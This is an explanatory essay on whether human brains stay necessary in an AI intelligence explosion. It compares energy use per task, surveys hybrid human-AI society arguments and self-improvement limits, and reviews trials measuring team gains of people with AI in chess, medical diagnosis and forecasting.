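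*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured the electricity five AI models used on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Another AI model compared each result with the work of an expert who had not used AI. The study counted the expert's time as saved only when the model's work was at least as good, but it also counted the energy spent on failures. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used 0.430 megajoules (119 Wh) per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours. At that rate, saving eight hours would require attempting 4.9 tasks and using about 580 Wh. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, saved less time per task but 2.8 times as much per unit of energy, so it would need only about 210 Wh to save eight hours.

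Those measurements cover processors and memory but leave out fans, power supplies and the cooling of the building. On the server that Luo and colleagues measured, parts of the first two kinds and other small components drew 19.5 per cent of the power. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates, multiplies by 1.13 for the building. Applying both corrections gives these totals:

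| Who does the work | Energy for eight hours of expert work |
|---|---|
| Person, brain alone | 160 Wh |
| Person, whole body | 800 Wh |
| Gemma 4 31B, processors and memory | 210 Wh |
| Gemma 4 31B, with the rest of the server and the building | 290 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, processors and memory | 580 Wh |
| GLM 5.2, with the rest of the server and the building | 820 Wh |

The brain alone beats both models. The whole body roughly ties with GLM 5.2 and loses to Gemma.

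These figures are rough. The calculation adds up the time saved over several tasks, and a single long job might use more energy. Luo and colleagues found that an AI agent's later steps tend to take longer and use more energy than its early ones. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 comparisons that Zeinali and colleagues checked, and their accounts leave out the time spent reviewing the machine's work. When they compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI themselves, the time it saved per unit of energy fell by 65 per cent, which would raise the 580 Wh to about 1,700. In the AI's favour, a person also uses energy outside work, for a total of about 2,400 Wh over the full day, and the expert's laptop draws about 30 watts in active use, more than the expert's brain.

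Other measurements vary widely. Luo and colleagues' server used about 830 Wh per task on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults for AI systems to fix. In *AgentStop*, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that a small model running on a consumer device used about 3 Wh per failed attempt on the same benchmark, though it solved fewer than one task in five. Energy use depends heavily on how many jobs a machine runs at once, because it can fetch the parameters from memory once and use them for every job. Luo and colleagues' server used 58 joules per token when running a single agent, but 0.92 joules per token when answering 16 chat requests a second.

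No company has published measurements of its leading AI agents' energy use, so only estimates exist. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated from eight weeks of his own logs that an average day with Anthropic's coding agent used about 3,000 Wh, and possibly anywhere from 1,200 to 5,900 Wh. He and the agent were working as a human-AI hybrid, and the agent used several times as much energy as his body would have used in eight hours.

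### Why watts need not decide

At 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, an ordinary household price in the United States, the 820 Wh in the table costs 14 cents. Renting the hardware to do the same work would cost about $9 at the prices that Zeinali and colleagues used. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, put a human software engineer at $120 an hour or more, which is at least $960 for the day. The price of electricity would therefore matter little to a company choosing between the hardware and an engineer.

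Ord is concerned that AI agents may become too expensive in other ways. In December 2025 he calculated that one model, OpenAI's o3, cost $350 for each hour of human work on the longest tasks it could manage. In reply, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the cost of AI relative to human labour had not risen from one leading model to the next. The dispute matters for how soon companies will replace people, but it is mostly about the price of computing, and energy is a small part of that price.

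A company in a hurry may also choose to use energy less efficiently. Zeinali and colleagues ran one model on a single chip and then on eight. The eight chips finished 22 per cent sooner but used 3.24 times the energy. That makes sense only if finishing first matters a lot, as it might in a race to build the next system.

Electricity would matter more if it ran short, since the work done per watt would then limit how many machines could run. Even then, at 820 Wh for eight hours of work, a one-gigawatt data centre with enough chips could do as much general professional work of this kind as ten million people, though copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Ostrovsky reports that the first phase of a new Meta data centre should have 1.7 gigawatts by early 2028. Machines are also becoming more efficient, while brains still need 20 watts. Google says it cut the energy of its median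 text prompt by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

People who already exist will eat whether or not they do AI research, so their thinking uses almost no extra energy. This is one reason to employ them while they are useful, but it doesn't help a company that wants twice as many researchers next month.

### Neurons without a person

Anyone who wants the efficiency of neurons can use cells grown in a dish instead of a person. In 2022 a team led by the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game *Pong*. The system, DishBrain, had about 800,000 cells, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*. Electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on where the ball was, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a regular, predictable signal,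 and when it missed they received noise. Play improved within five minutes, but not in the control conditions, which included cultures that received no feedback.

The company now sells a device called the CL1, which keeps human neurons alive on a silicon chip. In February 2026 the company posted a video in which about 200,000 neurons played *Doom*, a shooting game from 1993. Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom* describes how software turned the game's picture into patterns of electrical stimulation and treated certain patterns of neural firing as commands to shoot. The character clumsily explored corridors and fired at enemies, and it died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

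A video cannot show how much the neurons contributed to the play, because the software that translates between the game and the cells may do some of the learning. To find out, experimenters would have to run the same software with random signals in place of the neurons' firing and compare the scores. A human brain has about 430,000 times as many neurons as the culture. At the brain's average rate, 200,000 neurons would use about 50 millionths of a watt, but the equipment that feeds and warms them needs far more. Other researchers work with organoids, which are three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. No one can yet copy what one culture or organoid has learned into another. As hardware for an intelligence explosion, this tissue shares most of the brain's drawbacks, and it can so far do very little of what a brain can.

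If computers built from living neurons improved, biological neurons could remain in the loop after every person had left it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for one made of "cultured cortical tissue". Pearce might welcome such a machine if its neurons formed a unified mind. But it would not satisfy those who want people involved so that somebody can judge the results and stop the process. *Australian Researchers Teach Disembodied Human Brain Cells to Play Doom* (Miller, 2026) reports that the neurons in the CL1 grow from stem cells that donors gave in blood samples. Donating blood gives them no say in what the machine does. For questions of control, a computer built from human neurons belongs with the machine-only systems, because no person is doing any of its thinking.

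## Whether intelligence grows through societies that include people

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always grown when individuals combined into new kinds of society, and that the next great increase will therefore come from a society of people and AI agents. They think the familiar picture of the singularity, in which a single mind improves itself until nothing can rival it, is "almost certainly wrong". On their account, comparing one brain with one chip wrongly assumes that intelligence belongs to individuals.

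### From primate groups to trillions of agents

Evans and colleagues start their argument with primates, whose intelligence, they write, rose with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people pass on what they had learned, so nobody had to rediscover it all. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy extended it, because an institution can coordinate work over longer periods than any of its members can. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. He did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, and the system he worked in was, in effect, more intelligent than he was.

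Large language models come next in the series. Developers train them on a vast record of people explaining, arguing and instructing, so Evans and colleagues regard a model as a new form of human social intelligence. They infer that AI will advance as people did, through better-organised groups, and that "these systems will be hybrid". One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, or many people and agents might work together in shifting groups. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

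Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did. Language and writing brought enormous gains, but nobody used them to redesign the human brain, and the gains took thousands of years. A mixed society would produce an explosion in Good's sense only if it also built better AI systems at a growing rate.

The history also gives limited support to the word "hybrid". Every society in the series consisted of living members because nothing else could join, so we cannot tell from the series whether a society's members need to be alive. Evans and colleagues have a better point when they say that each new stage stays entangled with the one before. Bureaucracies, for example, consist of people rather than replacing them. But language produced a society that the other apes never joined, so history has precedents both for a new kind of society absorbing the members of the old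 one and for it leaving them behind.

### The voices in a reasoning model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on the experiments that the essay relies on. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied two Chinese reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Developers train such models to write out long working before they answer. Kim and colleagues gave these two models and four ordinary chat models the same 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. One of the chat models, DeepSeek-V3, shares a base model with R1.

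Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the working: asking and answering a question, shifting to a new point of view, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. After allowing for length, R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of view. The gaps between QwQ-32B and its chat counterpart were 46 and 38 points. The chat models rarely wrote this way whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion, so size does not explain the difference. In R1's working on one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five voices, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions.

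Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true number (0.86, where 1 would be perfect), and it matched words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. So the judge can tell real people apart, but it is less clear whether a model's working contains anything comparable, because the definition of conflicting views covers phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right", which people often say when working alone.

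To test whether the conversational style causes better answers, Kim and colleagues altered it directly in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of recognisable patterns, and chose a pattern that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Adding the pattern to the model's activity at every token raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

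Other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped only about 4 percentage points more than non-conversational ones, compared with 28 points from the surprise pattern. This suggests that talk in general matters less than stopping to reconsider. The altered model also checked its results about six more times per puzzle, but the statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar strategies and leaves the rest unexplained.

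In another experiment, Kim and colleagues took a base model with 3 billion parameters and rewarded it for solving these puzzles. They based 90 per cent of the reward on correct answers and 10 per cent on correct formatting, with nothing for dialogue. Over 250 rounds of training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and questions and conflicting views became more common in the model's reasoning. Attempts to reconcile those views hardly increased, so the reasoning came to look more like a series of competing attempts than a discussion reaching agreement.

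Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that this conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The interventions used small models, mostly on one arithmetic game, and Kim and colleagues have only correlations for the large models. Still, the evidence makes it plausible that challenging an answer from several directions improves it.

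### A society with nobody in it

Even if good reasoning does take several points of view, DeepSeek-R1 supplied all of them itself. No person took part in the conversations that Kim and colleagues counted, so if their results support the idea of a society of thought at all, they support one that can do without people, at least for puzzles and exam questions.

Evans and colleagues do not claim that the members of the coming society must be biological, and they expect that most will not be. They describe eight billion people among hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. At one trillion, there would be 125 agents for each person. They write that humans remain in the loop, but for a political reason. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, so they want institutions in which people and AI systems check one another.

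A better way to argue from plurality to people would be to appeal to diversity. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so if groups do well because their members make different ones, adding a person to a group of agents may help more than adding another agent. R1's voices differed in personality and expertise, according to the judge, but they all came from one set of parameters, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether their mistakes were independent. People could therefore be necessary in practice as long as their mistakes differ usefully from those of machines and they are right often enough to be worth consulting. But a company could also get some diversity by combining models that different laboratories trained in different ways, and only experiments can establish whether adding a person works better.

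### Companies that improve their own tools

Companies are clearer examples of hybrid systems, because people do much of the thinking in them. They have also been improving their own tools for decades. Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, uses this record in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* to argue against a sudden explosion. His favourite example is the chip maker Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores work on designing better processors, which then run the design software for the next generation. Despite this feedback loop, the time between doublings of computing power has stayed roughly constant, although each generation brought a larger absolute gain than the last.

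In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding extends an earlier version of Naam's case. He describes human ingenuity as one component in a huge system of tools that has always helped to build the next set of tools. If machines took over programming, and a million times as many agents worked on better software, he thinks something else would soon be in short supply, such as energy or hardware manufacturing. The question of whether intelligence can explode then becomes whether the economy can, and recent trends in economic growth and hardware give Vinding some reason to doubt it. Tyler started from the same partnership of people and machines but concluded that the explosion had already begun. They disagree mainly about how fast growth must be to count as an explosion, and less about the facts.

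Naam also offers a mathematical reason for expecting the gains to shrink. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41 per cent. The next gain would be 19 per cent, the one after that 9, and the total would approach

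2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2.

The process would never more than double the first AI's intelligence, however long it ran. This is one way Chalmers's proportionality thesis could fail. The argument's weakness is its assumption that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Naam borrows the square from approximate methods of simulating molecules and gives no evidence that it applies to designing minds. He accepts that a takeoff could happen if the difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence.

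In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. A company can do far more work at once than one person, but its people still think at human speed, and it cannot make a thousand copies of its best engineer.

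This difference weakens Intel as a guide to what machines would do alone. Its loop has always included engineers who need months to design a chip and factories that need months to make it, so its steady pace may reflect those delays and not a general law of self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the time each loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. A month-long human step would prevent that. But a hybrid with monthly rounds would still grow faster than exponentially if each round multiplied ability by more than the last, so the absence of a sudden takeoff would not rule out an explosion.

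Vinding's bottlenecks might also matter less to a feedback loop that improved only software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI systems that find better ways to build AI and run the results on existing chips. If these improvements can keep speeding up further improvements, a shortage of hardware will not prevent AI from becoming very powerful very quickly. That condition may not hold, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

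In September 2026, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* applied his doubts to machines working alone and estimated that, even with full automation, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has studied unpublished Anthropic data that outsiders cannot check, and is more impressed. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The dispute is about whether research yields enough to keep the loop going. If Naam is right, neither a hybrid nor a machine-only system will produce an intelligence explosion soon, but that would not be evidence that the work needs brains. Naam himself believes that engineers could build a mind out of something else.

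### Past human thought and living people

Evans and colleagues are right that language models depend on human thought, but most of that thought has already taken place. In the main stage of training, a developer has the model predict the next token in a passage and adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more likely. By doing this over an enormous collection of text, the model picks up much of what the writers knew and how they argued. The base model in Kim and colleagues' experiment probably got its conversational habits this way, since a reward can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

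None of this requires the writers to be alive. The cultural ratchet works because people can use knowledge without help from whoever discovered it, and machines can do the same. The first language models could not have been built without human thought, but that does not mean that their successors will need living brains. The future of the loop depends on how much *new* human input each improvement takes.

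Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires a great deal of human input. People compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Evans and colleagues doubt that this method could scale to billions of agents.

Training needs far less human input when a program can check the answers. Somebody has to write the rules of the arithmetic puzzle and a short program to test each solution, but the model can then practise on as many puzzles as its owner can afford to run. The rise from near zero to 58 per cent required no human examples of good reasoning beyond those in the original text. For board games, even that text is unnecessary. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules.

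Kim and colleagues also trained models to tell true political headlines from invented ones, using 23,299 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already assessed. This task shows a limit of automatic checking. A computer can compare a model's answer with PolitiFact's verdict as automatically as it checks arithmetic, but only because people have already investigated each claim. New headlines will need new investigations. An AI system could carry out some of them, but somebody would then need grounds for trusting its verdicts.

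Models can also write training material for other models. Before the reward training began, Kim and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters write dialogues in which several characters solve a problem together. They trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter model on these dialogues and another on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 rounds of reward training, the first copy solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles and the second 28 per cent. With a model from a different family, the figures after 150 rounds were 40 and 18 per cent. So machine-written text can speed up learning, and its form makes a difference. But the original 3-billion-parameter model eventually caught up without any dialogues, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the machine-written dialogues with ones written by people. The model that wrote the dialogues had also learned from human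 text, so the experiment shows that models need less new human writing, but not that they can do without existing human writing.

AI systems can take over some of the judging too. Gemini's counts of conversational and emotional behaviour agreed fairly well with a human rater's, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they agreed better with another AI model's, at 0.88. If that pattern is common, a developer who replaces human judges with several AI judges may overestimate how closely they match what people think because the AI judges agree with each other.

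The amount of new human input an intelligence explosion would need therefore depends on whether AI research is more like the arithmetic puzzle or the headlines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks it resembles the kind of mathematics at which models have suddenly improved. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. He expects persistence and many attempts to succeed in AI research too. Much of that research does produce a score, such as how well a new system predicts text or how quickly a program runs.

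Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that scores of this kind will not be enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but he thinks that getting good at solving problems requires a source of problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. In his view, a data centre that cut itself off from the world could become superb at the tests it already had without becoming more capable in general. Weyl has a similar worry about isolation. He says that digital systems cut off from people lack feedback that would keep them stable, and are of little use because they play no part in production.

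Reed supports the strong claim of "the only such source" with an argument but no measurements. AlphaZero kept finding new problems in its own games. Reed's argument is more persuasive for medicine or law, since a model cannot learn how a new drug affects patients from its own predictions. But learning from the world does not always require people. A machine can run chemical experiments or measure the weather without anyone's help, and when it does need people, it may need them as patients or customers rather than colleagues. A company that improves its agents by recording which answers customers reject is using new human input, even though those customers do none of the design work and may not know they are contributing.

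## When a person adds to what an AI system can do alone

To find out whether a person improves on what an AI system can do alone, an experimenter has to measure how well each does the same task alone and how well they do it together. The team gain is the pair's performance minus that of the better of the two alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60 per cent of cases correctly, an AI system 80 per cent, and the pair 75 per cent. The pair scores 15 percentage points higher than the doctor alone, but the team gain is minus 5 points because the AI alone would have diagnosed more cases correctly.

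For a person and a machine to do better together than the machine alone, the person must have knowledge the machine lacks, so that the person is sometimes right when the machine is wrong. The team also needs a way to tell which answer to trust in each case. A doctor who corrects one of the machine's errors but overrules it twice when it was right leaves more errors than the machine alone would have made, even if the correction came from real knowledge.

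### Combining two estimates

For example, an AI system and a person each estimate how many weeks a project will take. Neither is biased, so each one's errors average zero over many projects. The AI's error variance (its average squared error) is 1 and the person's is 9, so the person's typical error is three times as large.

Now mix the two estimates, with weight w on the person's and 1 − w on the AI's. If their errors are independent, the variance of the mixture is

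V = (1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 9.

The variance is lowest at w = 0.1, where it equals 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. So a person who is much less accurate than the machine can still reduce its error variance by a tenth. But if the pair weight their estimates equally, with w = 0.5, the same knowledge from the person raises the variance to 2.5, far worse than the machine's variance of 1 on its own.

Errors are rarely independent, since people and AI systems learn from many of the same sources. Let the AI's variance be a, the person's p, and the correlation between their errors ρ, and write c for the covariance, ρ√(ap). Then the best weight on the person and the resulting fall in variance are

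w* = (a − c) / (a + p − 2c)

gain = (a − c)² / (a + p − 2c).

The person's estimate should get a positive weight only if the correlation ρ is less than √(a/p), the ratio of the AI's typical error to the person's. In the example that ratio is one third. At a correlation of 0.2 the gain is below 2 per cent, and at one third the best weight is zero. Above one third the best weight is negative, which means adjusting the AI's estimate slightly away from the person's.

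The formula also shows why the gain from adding a person tends to shrink as the AI improves. If the AI's variance falls to 0.25 and the person stays the same, the error correlation at which the person adds nothing drops from a third to a sixth. Even if their errors are independent, the person now reduces the variance by only 2.7 per cent.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derived the same condition for forecasts of yes-or-no events and tested it with the machine as the less accurate forecaster. They took 4,974 questions with known outcomes and an existing forecast for each, mostly from prediction markets and crowds of human forecasters. Four openly available language models made their own forecasts without searching the web. The best model's error was 25 per cent higher than that of the existing forecasts. Yet when a program learned from past outcomes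 how much weight to give each source, the combined forecasts had 3.35 per cent less error than the existing forecasts alone. The benefit fell by about half if a model saw the existing forecast before making its own, as one would expect if it then repeated some of the same information. The models made their forecasts after the events had happened. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated after the models' training data ended, but they could not rule out that the models had been exposed to some of the answers.

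Many decisions do not allow this kind of mixing. If two advisers recommend different drugs, a doctor cannot prescribe nine tenths of one and a tenth of the other, so somebody has to choose one drug.

### What happened to centaur chess

The most famous example of a team gain comes from chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov recalls asking, after he lost to Deep Blue, "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" The result was Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer. Some of the world's best players competed in it in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002.

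In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament that anyone could enter, in teams with other players, computers or both. The prize money attracted groups of grandmasters with several machines. Kasparov reports that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs using three computers won the tournament. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the machines to look deeply into particular positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

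The amateurs knew much less about chess than their opponents did, so on Kasparov's account their advantage lay mainly in managing advice. One tournament cannot establish that, and the winners also had three computers. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by the average size of their errors. So even in their best years, the advantage of these teams, known as "centaurs", depended on how it was measured. *Modeling the Centaur*, a study that simulates such teams, is less equivocal about the same tournaments and credits the centaurs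 with beating the best humans and the best machines.

Chess engines kept improving. Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov later summed up the rivalry by saying that people were supreme for millennia and machines were weak opponents for decades, but the two were closely matched for only a few years before machines moved ahead for good.

Correspondence chess is the best place to see whether an engine still benefits from a human partner. Players have days to think about each move and are allowed to use computers. The 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, produced 126 draws and only 10 wins, all because one player, a former world champion, had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title.

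The lack of wins may be evidence that the competitors no longer had useful ideas that the engines lacked, but it does not prove that people add nothing, because every competitor had engines and no engine entered by itself. If sound engine play is enough to draw, a person could improve the moves and never win. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* suggests, with admittedly low confidence, that people help by telling the engine which openings to analyse. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* makes a similar claim, but does so while praising a database of such games. Entering an engine by itself in the next final would provide better evidence than either source.

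Munkittrick based much of his case for a "Cybernetic Singularity" on Advanced Chess. Writing in Discover three years after the last of the freestyle tournaments that Regan analysed, he said human-computer pairs had an advantage because people were better at strategy and computers at tactics. That division of labour lasts only while computers are worse than people at strategy.

### Averages over many experiments

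Chess is one game, and other tasks might suit people better. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for gains from combining people and AI in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set provided 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

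People with AI did much better than people without it, by 0.64. But compared with whichever of the two was better alone, the pairs did worse by 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. (Taking the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline flatters the baseline a little, so the true loss may be slightly smaller.)

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options and the team gain was −0.27. For tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, it was +0.19. Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably was not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the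 AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The team gain was +0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In the same set-up, people identified fake hotel reviews with only 55 per cent accuracy and the AI again with 73 per cent, but together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion of it. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

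This explanation is discouraging for anyone who wants people to stay useful in an intelligence explosion. As machines overtake people at a task, people lose at the same time their knowledge advantage and their ability to judge the machine's advice.

Most of those experiments used older AI systems that did one narrow job. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, combining 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. That loss is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is not good evidence that collaboration has got worse. Teams gained more when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot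 establish whether the division of labour was the cause.

*AutoAnalysis* is itself a human-AI hybrid. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked 30 papers at each stage. They warn that the agents may have missed or misread studies. Nobody has measured whether a purely human team would have finished working through the 15,495 candidate papers, or whether it would have made fewer mistakes.

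### Doctors with and without AI

Medical diagnosis is a good place to examine these averages more closely, because researchers can give doctors and machines the same written cases with known answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with access to a language model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without access. Some people blamed the doctors' inexperience with such tools.

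Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) designed a version of GPT-4 for collaboration and tested it in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. It analysed a case independently, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and pointed out where they disagreed. Seventy American doctors used it, some seeing the AI's analysis before giving their own and others afterwards. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of difficult kidney cases. A randomly chosen group saw GPT-5's suggestions after answering and could then revise their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology made 736 decisions,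 first alone and then with a system that ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and cited medical sources.

| Trial | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Team gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% | −5 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | −19.6 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | −4.9 |

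Everett and colleagues' differences from the AI alone are small enough to be chance, so their trial is compatible with a team gain of zero. The AI's 87.5 per cent in the last row follows from counts that Chanda and colleagues give for different purposes. Those counts also make it possible to test the two conditions for a team gain separately:

| Who was right at first | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 473 |
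| Only the AI | 171 |
| Only the doctor | 48 |
| Neither | 44 |

The doctors had knowledge the AI lacked, since they were right in 48 decisions where it was wrong. If they had always known which answer to trust, the pairs would have been right in 692 of the 736 decisions, or 94 per cent, for a team gain of 6.5 points. But they accepted the AI's answer in only 110 of the 171 cases where it alone was right, and they gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 where they alone were right. The citations contributed to the second kind of error. Doctors abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one, compared with 2 of the other 25.

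The kidney doctors mostly erred by trusting GPT-5 too little. It was right on 178 answers that they had initially got wrong, but they corrected only 85 of these. They changed only one correct answer in 69 to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described similar behaviour in a study of 227 radiologists. An AI model read chest X-rays better than 78 per cent of them, but showing them its readings did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave those readings too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI should handle the cases it is confident about and doctors the rest. People would keep a role, but it would shrink as better models became justifiably confident about more cases.

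The order of work can also remove the independence that makes a second opinion useful. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, when the doctor went first and the AI could see the doctor's answer, the AI's supposedly independent list included all the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely in 3 per cent of cases.

All these trials gave doctor and machine the same written summary. In a clinic the doctor can also see that the patient is limping, ask another question, or doubt the patient's account. Written cases remove most of that private information, which is a good reason to expect the doctor to add something. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial under ordinary conditions in Kenya, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients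 when the officers had a language model's help and 2.0 per cent when they did not, a difference that was not significant. No patients were treated by the model alone, so the trial cannot show what the officers added. It does suggest that an AI's advantage on written cases may be hard to turn into better care.

An AI researcher's private information is mostly what they have noticed but not written down, such as a suspicion that a certain test is unreliable. Code, experimental results and published papers are already in files that a machine can read. A company that wanted to do without its researchers could ask them to start writing down what they notice.

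### Forecasts and different kinds of machine

Forecasting is a useful test because nobody knows the answer when the experiment takes place. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a set of language models which project in each pair would raise more. The best person's ranking correlated with the eventual result at 0.45, and the ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.74. That means the person put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order and Gemini about 79 per cent. No combination of people and models that the researchers tried did better than Gemini alone.

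Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, is more hopeful about people, or at least about some of them. In this pilot study, 77 volunteers in California forecast events on which people were betting real money, either without AI or with one of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Ming scored them by squared error on a scale where lower is better and answering "50 per cent" every time earns 25:

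| Forecasters | Number | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
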